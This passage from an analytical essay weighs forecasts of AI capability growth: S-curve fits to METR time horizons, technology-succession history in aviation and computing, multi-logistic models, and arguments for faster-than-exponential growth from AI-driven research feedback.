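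Every curve in the table was also tested on the same models used to fit it, which Ge and colleagues list as a key limitation and attribute to the small number of models. An extra adjustable number nearly always improves such a fit, whether or not it improves forecasts. METR's exponential has two, the single S-curve has three, and the two-part model has more than either. Ge and colleagues also compared the three versions of the two-part model, which they fitted in similar ways, and drew the narrower conclusion that S-shaped growth looks more plausible than exponential growth within that model. But the measure is still squared minutes, so the newest models dominate this comparison too.

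### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues recognise that data alone cannot rule out either curve, so they also offer a reason to expect slowing. On their account, reasoning took over as the source of growth when larger models became too expensive. Techniques tend to improve fastest when they are new, so the gains from reasoning should fade too.

They write the horizon of a model released at date *d* as

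$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, s\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here *b* is base ability, *r* is now reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. *s* is 1 if a model has been trained to reason and has reasoning turned on, and 0 otherwise. In the main version, *b* and *r* each follow their own S-curve. The two abilities multiply because, on this view, reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better.

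The fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after the release of o1-preview. It puts the inflection point of reasoning ability at 6 June 2026, exactly a year after that of the single curve and four months after the date on the paper. Under the single curve, absolute growth had already peaked by the paper's date, while the two-part model allows fast growth until about the middle of 2026.

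### The theorem on products of S-curves

The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler model, with *k* technologies instead of two. Each follows the same S-curve from 0 to 1, and their inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart. Multiplying them gives

$$f(x) = \sigma(x-\alpha)\,\sigma(x-2\alpha)\cdots\sigma(x-k\alpha), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where *x* is time and α is at least 2. The theorem says that the product grows exponentially at first, *k* times as fast as any one technology would alone. It then keeps growing, but by a smaller and smaller percentage, as one technology after another levels off. Once the last technology has passed its inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it has at most two doublings left.

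For the middle phase, Ge and colleagues give the approximation

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

The formula for this "squared exponential growth" describes the rising side of a bell curve, because its squared term is negative. The growth rate is about *k* − *x*/α, which falls steadily to zero, although the name suggests acceleration.

A short calculation shows that the growth rate falls throughout, including in the early phase that looks exponential. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add. The growth rate of a single S-curve σ(*u*) is 1 − σ(*u*), so the growth rate of the product is

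$$\frac{1}{f}\frac{df}{dx} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\bigr)$$

The combined growth rate is a sum of terms that each shrink over time, so it shrinks too. With three technologies whose inflection points are far apart, it starts at three times the growth rate of a single technology, drops to about twice that rate after the first levels off, then to about the single-technology rate after the second, and finally to zero. The doubling time keeps getting longer, and the curve on a logarithmic chart bends downwards from beginning to end.

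In METR's series, by contrast, the doubling time is much shorter for models released since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. The theorem's model cannot produce such a change, so it does not describe the history that Ge and colleagues want to explain, though it may describe what happens after the last technology has arrived.

In their fitted model, total growth can speed up even while base ability is slowing down, because of the switch. Before September 2024, *s* is zero and only base ability contributes to growth. When reasoning models arrive, the second factor adds its own growth to that of the first. This explains the data better than the theorem does, but it means the theorem doesn't prove that the fitted model is right.

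In both versions, the plateau follows from the assumption that the number of technologies is fixed, because a product of a fixed number of factors that each have a ceiling must also have a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model builds in the idea that progress will plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs. They leave it to people with knowledge of the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

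### How the two forecasts did

The single curve failed fifteen days after the paper's date, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. The model's horizon, after METR's March 2026 correction, is 12 hours, more than three times the curve's implied ceiling of 200 minutes.

METR had changed its tasks in January, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Among the models METR had measured on both sets of tasks, GPT-5 had the largest increase, at 55%. Dividing 12 hours by 1.55 gives about 7.7 hours, still more than twice the ceiling. The estimate falls to the ceiling only if one starts from the bottom of the confidence interval, 5 hours, and also applies the full 55% adjustment.

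Claude Mythos Preview makes even that reading hard to defend, because the lower bound on its time horizon, 16 hours, is nearly five times the ceiling. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling could still fit all these points, but the horizons up to November 2025 did not show where the ceiling was.

These results do not refute the two-part model in the same way. Ge and colleagues report that its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flatten only afterwards. Results from before July could show that the model's projected horizons were too high or too low, but they would give little reason to prefer the exponential.

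Both forecasts were too low. The rough refit of METR's old exponential gives a time horizon of about three hours for February 2026, and the two-part model should have been close to that. The measured horizon was 12 hours, four times as long. The new tasks and noise may explain part of the gap, but the 2019–2025 exponential and the two-part model both grew too slowly to match the models of 2026.

The two-part model can also be tested after July, because its inflection dates limit how much growth is left. In the model, base ability was past half of its ceiling by 6 June 2026 and reasoning ability was at half of its own, so base ability and the factor that reasoning contributes could each grow by less than a factor of two. The horizon could therefore never reach four times its June 2026 level. METR's old exponential, extended to early July, gives a horizon of roughly five hours. If the two-part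 model's horizon was near five hours, its ceiling was below about 20 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the first large test after that date. According to the press accounts described earlier, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could complete tasks of about a working week. Forty hours is twice the highest ceiling that the fitted dates allow. This comparison is less secure than the one for the single curve, because METR had changed its tasks again and the 20-hour ceiling comes from extending a line by more than seven months. The test also came only a few months after the supposed inflection point. But nothing in the reported numbers suggests that gains from reasoning had begun to slow in June 2026.

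A defender of the two-part model could reply that a further breakthrough must have happened since then, so the forecast of a plateau no longer applied. This is a fair reading of the paper, but it makes the model very hard to test. Unless someone defines beforehand what counts as a breakthrough, any continued growth can be explained by an unnoticed one. The testable part of the model was its dates, 2024 and 2026, and the second now looks too early.

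### The caveats and the critics

Ge and colleagues raise most of the objections to their paper themselves. Besides the problems with the error table, they say that their theorem depends critically on the assumption of multiplication, which still needs substantial work to validate. They also say that two components are too few, because earlier gains came partly from basic training in following instructions, and later ones partly from data sets made for reasoning tasks and perhaps from unpublished company methods. They lacked the information to separate these factors. They ask people to check which forecasts did better as new models come out.

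The paper's abstract states that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", but the body calls continued exponential growth plausible. The fits support the more cautious statement in the body. An S-curve matched 15 noisy points well, but so did an exponential when errors are measured in logarithms.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Second place goes to forecasts that repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off, and third to United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening. He reproduces a chart in which the next model released is far above the S-curve of Ge and colleagues.

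This is a sound criticism of the single curve. But Alexander does not discuss the two-part model or mention that Ge and colleagues said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast. His examples also cannot show how often predictions of a plateau fail, since he picked them because they had failed. In the same essay he describes the airspeed record, which did level off, at about 3,500 km/h. A forecaster who predicted that plateau a little early would have seemed wrong for a few years before turning out to be right.

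The later version of the paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is firmer. The February title asked whether AI capabilities were increasing exponentially and offered "a competing hypothesis", while the new one is *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still says that the inflection point has already passed in METR's "current data", though that data was out of date within weeks of the first version. It now also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and for better academic discussion.

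By November 2026, the sceptical case had moved from METR's chart to evidence from real work, such as the slow growth that Naam found in the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents. This evidence avoids the main problem with the S-curve fits, which is that they depend on guessing a ceiling. But slow growth is evidence of a slowdown only if the same series grew faster earlier, and OpenAI's figures go back no further than March 2026.

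Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for signs of a coming slowdown. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check this finding. METR also says its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident in the conclusion.

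## The case that progress is a succession of S-curves

Ge and colleagues got a plateau because they assumed a fixed number of techniques. If new techniques keep arriving, each can have a ceiling while overall performance keeps rising. Propeller aircraft have become only slightly faster since 1939, but the switch to jets made aircraft in general much faster. People who see AI this way expect capabilities to keep rising as long as a successor technology is ready in time.

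### The S-curve in studies of innovation

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the S-curve among managers in *Innovation* (1986). He plotted performance against effort, meaning the money and research put into a technique. Early effort achieves little while engineers are still learning, then the returns improve, and finally each gain takes more effort than the one before. In one of his cases, the cord that reinforces car tyres, cotton was replaced by rayon, then nylon, then polyester. DuPont lost much of the market after it kept improving nylon while its rival Celanese developed polyester. Foster advised managers to watch for falling returns and change techniques early.

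His choice of axis matters for AI, where spending has grown exponentially. Suppose each doubling of effort adds ten points to a score. The first doubling costs an extra $1 million and the tenth an extra $512 million, so a chart of the score against money flattens steadily. But if the budget doubles every year, the score rises by ten points a year, and a chart against time shows no slowing until the budget stops doubling.

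*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes two reasons innovation researchers give for why a technology matures. The technology may reach a limit of size or scale, or firms may start investing in alternatives. In the second case the switch causes the slowdown, although on a chart the slowdown looks like the cause of the switch.

In a pair of papers, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School presented evidence of this from the disk drive industry. The first paper deals with components, such as the heads that read and write data. Their performance followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. Some manufacturers got far more out of an established component than competitors that had moved on. Christensen concluded that forecasting a technology's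 maturity may cause its progress to stall, because engineers then stop working on it. Firms that switched early gained no advantage over firms that kept improving the old component.

His second paper covers changes in the design of the whole drive, whose disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25 and then 3.5. Each smaller drive at first stored less than the larger ones, so established customers had little use for it, and anyone tracking only capacity would have dismissed it. New firms sold the small drives to makers of minicomputers, desktop computers and portables, who valued their compactness. Capacity then grew quickly enough for the small drives to take over the older markets as well.

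Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, and his co-authors take this further by treating the S-curve as an envelope around the results a firm could get, depending on how much it explores new approaches and how much it exploits those it has. On this view, nobody can infer a technology's ceiling from the results of the firms that happened to develop it.

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis collected performance histories for 14 technologies in four markets and found that they did not fit a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, and the paths of rival technologies crossed several times or never. Sood and Tellis were testing the standard picture, in which a new technology starts below the old one, follows an S-curve, overtakes the old one once and stays ahead.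 They thought this belief rested on scattered evidence and partly circular definitions.

Sood and Tellis describe two lighting technologies whose performance curves crossed twice. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which were improving every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in the lead. An S-curve fitted to gas discharge during the flat period would have shown a convincing but false ceiling. This also weakens the simple version of succession, because an old technique may improve again after it seems to have finished.

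### Airspeed records

In the history of airspeed, new techniques repeatedly took over from older ones until these replacements stopped. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander counts three or four generations of technology in that history. The table lists selected official records.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston and propeller | 204 |
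| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston and propeller | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet with air bypass | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet with air bypass | 3,530 |

From 1913 to 1965, the world air speed record doubled about every 13 years. It rose by 6% over the next 11 years and has not been broken since. If the earlier rate had continued to 2026, the record would be about 88,000 km/h, roughly three times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

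Propeller aircraft approached a physical limit because drag rises sharply and propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips near the speed of sound. Fifty years after the 1939 record, the fastest piston aircraft, a modified racer called *Rare Bear*, flew at 850 km/h, only 13% faster. But the jet engine was already in development by the time it was needed. The British engineer Frank Whittle had applied for his patent in 1930, when propeller aircraft were still gaining speed quickly.

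Jets later ran into heat. Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop at its nose warms up to

$$T_0 = T\left(1 + 0.2\,M^2\right)$$

where *T* is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and *M* is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere, *T* is about 217 K, or −56 °C. At twice the speed of sound, the formula gives 117 °C, which aluminium can stand. At 3.2 times, close to the SR-71's top speed, it gives about 390 °C, and Lockheed had to build the aircraft mostly from titanium. At six times the speed of sound it gives about 1,500 °C.

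Even that wasn't an absolute barrier. In 1967 the X-15, an American rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h. It falls outside the official series because it did not take off under its own power. The next technique therefore existed before the record stopped rising, but it had no use that justified the price. Satellites could photograph a country without risking a pilot, and missiles could deliver bombs. In civil aviation, only two airlines bought Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Alexander likewise attributes the end of the series to a lack of economic and regulatory will. (He calls the last generation in his chart ramjets, which are engines with no spinning compressor, but the SR-71's engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed.)

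### Computing performance

Computing went through more changes of technique than aviation and kept improving. Electromechanical relays replaced gears, followed by vacuum tubes, single transistors, and then chips with many transistors on one piece of silicon. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. He also found that growth abruptly became much faster around the Second World War, so the succession of techniques did not produce a constant growth rate.

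Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, is the clearest case of one technique saturating. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, and a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz, less than double the Pentium 4's speed.

Heat was again the obstacle. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly

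$$P = C\,V^2 f$$

with *C* for its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), *V* for voltage and *f* for clock speed. Suppose that engineers shrink a transistor's width and length by a factor of 1.4, so that twice as many fit in the same area. Capacitance falls by 1.4. For decades they could also cut the voltage by 1.4 and raise the clock speed by 1.4, which halved the power per transistor. Twice as many transistors at half the power gave off the same heat as before. By about 2005, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors leaked too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinking and speeding up leaves the power per transistor unchanged, and the heat from the chip doubles.

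Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and began selling chips with two processors in 2005. Software had to divide its work between the two processors to benefit. Some work divides very well, such as drawing video-game images. Nvidia and other companies already sold graphics chips with many small processors for that purpose. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program, on two gaming graphics cards.

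This handover is visible in the speed of the world's top-ranked supercomputer, which doubled about every 13 months from 1993 to 2008 and about every 18 months from 2008 to 2024. Buyers also had to pay for much larger machines. El Capitan, the leader in 2024, drew about 12 times as much power as Roadrunner, the leader in 2008. Performance per watt doubled only about every 28 months over that period.

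In both computing and aviation, a particular technique reached its physical limits and an alternative was available. In computing, gamers had already paid to develop the alternative, and customers wanted more calculations per second regardless of how the chips produced them. In aviation, each further increase in speed needed new materials and engines, and the likely customers had found other ways to get what speed had given them.

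### The sequence of techniques in language models

People who see progress in language models as a succession of S-curves usually start with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI improved its models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Reinforcement learning, including the training behind reasoning models, then became a major source of gains. Developers also trained models to act as agents, which run programs, search the web and correct their own mistakes over many steps.

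For this to be a succession like the one from propellers to jets, pre-training should have levelled off before reasoning took over. It is hard to say what levelling off would mean, because pre-training shows Foster's falling returns from the start. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that prediction error falls roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11%. This curve has no inflection point at which gains suddenly collapse, so the practical limit comes when the next tenfold increase costs more than it is worth.

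The lull between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is weak evidence of diminishing returns, though Marcus took it as a sign of them. OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than for GPT-4, which suggests it was making its models cheaper to run. Neither release was a test of what a much larger pre-training run would achieve.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a better test. OpenAI described it as its largest model yet, and it did not reason before answering. It scored 37% on a mathematics competition for strong school students, against 9% for GPT-4o, and 38% on real software bugs, against 31%, so pre-training was still producing gains. But o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model, scored 87% and 61% on the same tests, and OpenAI charged about 34 times as much per word of output for GPT-4.5. The gap in cost per answer was smaller, since reasoning models write many words before they answer, but reasoning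 was still a far cheaper way to improve at mathematics and programming.

Google's experience also counts against a ceiling. When the company released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the project, credited better pre-training for part of a very large gain and said he saw no walls ahead. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training. Still, no public result shows pre-training flattening the way piston aircraft or clock speeds did. The two-part model of base and reasoning ability does give a date for such a slowdown, but the date is an inference from the combined results.

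The step from reasoning to agents fits the pattern even less well. In April 2025, only seven months after the first reasoning model, OpenAI released o3, which it had trained to use tools while reasoning. Reasoning was still improving quickly then. METR's tests already gave models access to a computer before reasoning models existed, so its time horizons mix the gains from all these techniques.

The techniques also build on one another more than propellers and jets did. A reasoning model starts as a pre-trained model, and an agent is usually a reasoning model with tools. Chips are a closer comparison, because graphics processors use the same shrinking transistors as the processors whose clock speeds stalled. Christensen's finding also applies here. If laboratories believe pre-training has matured and move their computing power to reinforcement learning, pre-training will appear to flatten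 whether or not it was near its limit.

### A multi-logistic model of AI development

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, turned the idea of succession into an equation covering the whole history of AI. They add up several logistic curves:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t-m_i)/w_i}}$$

Each wave *i* contributes at most *a*ᵢ, grows fastest at its midpoint *m*ᵢ, and takes longer if *w*ᵢ is larger. Their main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, collected by Our World in Data. They fit three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They expect the current wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. They conclude that a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses people and improves explosively, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

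They call a wave fading when it is close to its ceiling. They date the end of a wave to two standard deviations after its midpoint, when a logistic curve has covered 97% of its rise. For the current wave that is 2040, when they expect the total number of well-known systems to be about twice the 2023 total.

The data measure the number of systems, not their capabilities. The count would flatten if developers released fewer notable systems each year, even if each one was much more capable than the last. A midpoint in 2024 therefore means that the number of new systems per year peaked around then, which doesn't conflict with METR's finding that time horizons have grown quickly since.

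The estimated ceiling is also unstable. Jin and colleagues fit the same model separately to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two.

| Systems counted | Midpoint of current wave | Ceiling of current wave |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2024 | 1,665 |
| Universities | 2017 | 310 |
| Companies | 2022 | 597 |
| Collaborations | 2021 | 285 |

The separate curves and the combined curve for all systems describe the past data equally well but imply very different futures. Leaving aside the constant *a*₀, the separate curves add up to about 770 systems in 2023, almost exactly the combined curve's figure. But their ceilings for the current wave add up to only about 1,190, against 1,665 for the combined curve, and each has an earlier midpoint than the combined curve.

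Jin and colleagues report that their multi-logistic model fits far better than an exponential, which they say strongly refutes the view that AI will continue to grow exponentially. But beating a single exponential over 73 years, including two long slumps, is little evidence about the present wave. A rival formula, the log-periodic power law, which physicists developed to describe financial bubbles, did almost as well on a standard score that penalises extra parameters (168.88 against 168.55, where lower is better), though its average percentage error was larger, at 15% against 3%. In its usual form, this formula describes growth that speeds up towards a critical date, so the near tie on the main score gives little support to a forecast of slowing.

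As a cross-check, they fitted a single S-curve to the number of AI papers on a large preprint website from 2008 to 2023. The fitted curve reaches its midpoint in late 2024 and ends around 2036. But the curve for papers on language reaches its midpoint in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT set off a surge of research on the subject.

Jin and colleagues also fitted single S-curves to the number of internet users and to the average number of transistors in new graphics chips. Both curves approach saturation after 2035. World population sets a ceiling on internet users, but nothing comparable sets one for transistors. Jin and colleagues also include no successor curves for hardware, although they include three for AI.

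### How soon another transformer might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander tries to estimate directly how long a successor will take to arrive. He addresses people who think that language models can't lead to human-level AI without a new technique, and that such AI is therefore far off. Two prominent sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, think the field went wrong with the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models use.

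He applies Lindy's law to the nine years since then, which gives a median wait of another nine years for an equally important advance and a 25% chance of one within three years, from 3/(9 + 3). For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five. He considers these waits an upper bound, because the field has more researchers than ever and AI systems may soon join them. He also expects laboratories to put a new technique to use quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

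Alexander then argues that even if language models hit a wall, finding a new technique may cause little delay. Laboratories have little reason to gamble on alternatives while scaling works. Once it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which growth would resume at the old rate from where it stopped.

The rest of his calculation doesn't support such a smooth transition. If current techniques stall two years from now, his rule gives a 2/11, or 18%, chance that a successor as important as the transformer will have appeared by then. If it hasn't, 11 years will have passed since the transformer, and the median wait will be another 11 years. A short interruption is likely only if a smaller advance is enough, or if researchers find big advances faster when they need them.

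Alexander's list of landmarks gives mixed support for that second possibility. It includes neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a neural network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He says that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances roughly constant, but the gaps since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. The shrinking gaps help his case, but the last two advances are probably smaller than the transformer, and people remember recent steps in more detail. Intel's quick change to chips with two processors is a better precedent for a short handover, although growth resumed at a different rate.

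### What the theory can forecast

Critics can object that the succession view fits any outcome, since it can attribute continued growth to a new technique and a halt to the lack of one. The multi-logistic model has the same weakness, because each added wave brings three more adjustable numbers, and enough waves will fit almost any rising series. Its forecast of a fade by 2040 assumes no fourth wave, and the data up to 2023 contain no information about whether one will come.

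The best reply is that researchers can predict irregular progress and check the predictions on data they set aside. Sood and colleagues did this with the Step And Wait (SAW) model, which treats a technology's performance as flat periods separated by jumps and predicts when the next jump will come and how large it will be. They held back the latest five years of data on 25 technologies in six markets, including batteries, printers and computer memory, and tested the model on those years.

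SAW combines a technology's own history with the history of the others. Without the adjustments for market conditions, the expected wait after *n* earlier waits *T*₁ to *T*ₙ is

$$\text{expected wait} = \frac{K\,(b + T_1 + \dots + T_n)}{Kn + a - 1}$$

The numbers *K*, *a* and *b* come from the other technologies. For a technology with no history, *n* is zero and the formula gives a typical wait for technologies in general. As *n* grows, the result approaches the average of the technology's own waits.

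Sood and colleagues report that SAW predicted better than traditional methods, including two well-known S-curve models. They also found that Moore's law and Kryder's law, its equivalent for hard drives, did not hold for all technologies even within one market. The flat periods partly reflect their method, which records only the best product on sale, so laboratory progress does not appear in their data until a company sells the result. But SAW's forecasts could have been wrong, which answers the objection that a theory of irregular progress cannot be tested.

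It answers only part of the objection, though. SAW measures time from when a technology enters the market. It can estimate how a new kind of battery will improve, even one with no track record, but not when someone will invent it. The succession view of AI depends on that date. Language models have had only a handful of major techniques so far, so an estimate for them would depend mostly on which other technologies were chosen for comparison.

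A forecaster can still make the view testable by naming the candidate successor, its likely cost and its buyers before the old technique stalls. In 1965, rocket planes were a working successor to jets, but they were expensive and had few customers, which pointed to a halt. In 2004, graphics chips were already selling in large numbers, which pointed to continued progress. AI companies today have paying customers and plenty of capital, so a halt for lack of demand looks unlikely in the next few years. If progress stalled for several years even though laboratories could afford to try the alternatives, that would be strong evidence against expecting a successor to arrive on time.

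## The case that growth is faster than exponential

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. One argument for expecting this is that AI systems may help researchers find new techniques sooner. A second, independent argument comes from the definition of the time horizon. A model that could do any task people can do would have an unlimited horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

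### Why the horizon could outrun any exponential

A system that could do everything human experts can might succeed more than half the time at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. An exponential is finite on every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must rise above its exponential trend beforehand.

A simple model of failure shows how this could happen without infinite ability. Suppose that in each hour of a task, a model has the same small chance *λ* of making a mistake it can't recover from. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours, and its 50% horizon *h*, are then

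$$p(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate could explain METR's early results. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each hour of a task, its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 69 hours. At 0.1%, the horizon is about 690 hours. For the horizon to grow exponentially, the failure rate has to halve at regular intervals. If models learned to notice and repair most of their own mistakes, the rate might fall tenfold within a year or two, and the horizon would rise tenfold.

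*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, argues that later doublings in the length of tasks models can complete may be easier than earlier ones because they require fewer new skills. A week-long task requires planning and record-keeping that a one-hour task doesn't, but a two-year project requires few skills that a one-year project doesn't.

This argument doesn't establish when the horizon will start growing faster than exponentially. It could keep doubling every few months until it reached thousands of hours and only then speed up. The argument also assumes that a system matching human experts at everything will arrive, which many people who expect a plateau would dispute. An infinite horizon would mean only that the system had caught up with people. On a chart of the share of human tasks it could do, the same event would appear as a curve flattening at 100%.

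### The AI Futures parameter

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, includes this argument in its forecasts as a parameter. In one version of the forecast behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. The group's December 2025 model has a similar parameter but measures the difficulty of a doubling in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). The parameter is 1 if all doublings are equally hard, more than 1 if they get harder, and less than 1 if they get easier.

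If effective compute grows at a steady rate, easier doublings are also quicker ones. Let *D* be the length of the next doubling and *f* the factor by which each one shrinks or stretches. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

$$D + fD + f^2D + \dots + f^{\,n-1}D = D\,\frac{1-f^{\,n}}{1-f}$$

When *f* is below 1, this sum never exceeds *D*/(1 − *f*), and the horizon becomes infinite after that amount of time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The dates below use METR's later figure of 3.6 months and a starting horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

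| Each doubling takes | Horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) | Horizon of 100 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | October 2028 | May 2033 | Never |
| The same time | May 2028 | May 2030 | Never |
| 5% less | March 2028 | June 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10% less | January 2028 | November 2028 | September 2029 |
| 20% less | September 2027 | January 2028 | March 2028 |

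The parameter has little effect on the forecast for the next year or so but a large effect after that. The date for a one-year horizon differs by 13 months between the top and bottom rows, and the date for a 100-year horizon differs by more than five years. Measurements can't determine the parameter's value early enough to be useful. With a 5% reduction per doubling, the next three doublings together take only about two weeks less than they would under plain exponential growth, and METR's error bars are far too wide to detect that difference.

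The blogger titotal objected in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025) that such curves barely depend on how capable models are today. In the table's 10% row, starting from a horizon of 40 seconds instead of 40 hours would delay the date for 100 working years by only seven months and wouldn't change the date for an infinite horizon. Under exponential growth, the delay would be three and a half years. A forecast with a shrinking doubling time therefore depends mostly on the chosen value of *f*.

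Past models provide a rough check on that value. Extended backwards from GPT-6 Astra, the 10% curve reaches a horizon of 2 seconds in 2013, six years before GPT-2 did. A 5% reduction fits much better, reaching that horizon in December 2018, two months before GPT-2, and GPT-4's horizon about three months before GPT-4's release. But a single increase in the growth rate around 2024 would produce a similar fit, and METR changed its tasks during this period. The past data are therefore evidence against a large constant reduction, but they don't establish that there is a small one.

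### The research feedback loop

The other argument is that AI could speed up its own development. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If faster research leads to better AI, which then speeds up research further, growth could accelerate on any measure, not only the time horizon.

Discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances, which works against faster-than-exponential growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a roughly steady percentage rate only because the industry kept adding researchers.

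Two numbers describe the contest. Suppose that in the long run, each 1% increase in research input improves AI by *r*%, and that each 1% improvement in AI adds *s*% to research input. Research input also grows at a rate *g*ᵣ as companies hire people and buy chips. The growth rate of AI, *g*, then satisfies

$$g = r\,(g_r + s\,g), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{r\,g_r}{1 - rs}$$

The product *rs* is the strength of the loop. At a strength of 0.5, AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop, and at 0.8 it is five times as fast. In both cases growth settles at a steady rate and still depends on new people and chips. At a strength of 1, the loop can sustain exponential growth with no new outside input, and above 1 the doubling time keeps shrinking.

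If AI did all the research, *s* could reach 1, and whether the loop faded or accelerated would depend on *r*. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The loop fades at the low end and accelerates sharply at the high end. At 1.2, if doubling the research effort doubles the pace of research at any given moment, each doubling of AI software takes about 11% less time than the last. That is close to the 10% in the *AI 2027* forecast, which comes from a different argument.

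AI does not yet do all the research, so *s* is lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and algorithmic research also needs computing power for experiments. Better algorithms also account for only perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data.

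Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, reached a higher estimate using data on Anthropic's code. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Even if his estimate is right, the pace of AI progress may not have doubled, because computing power for experiments may not have grown as much as researchers' output.

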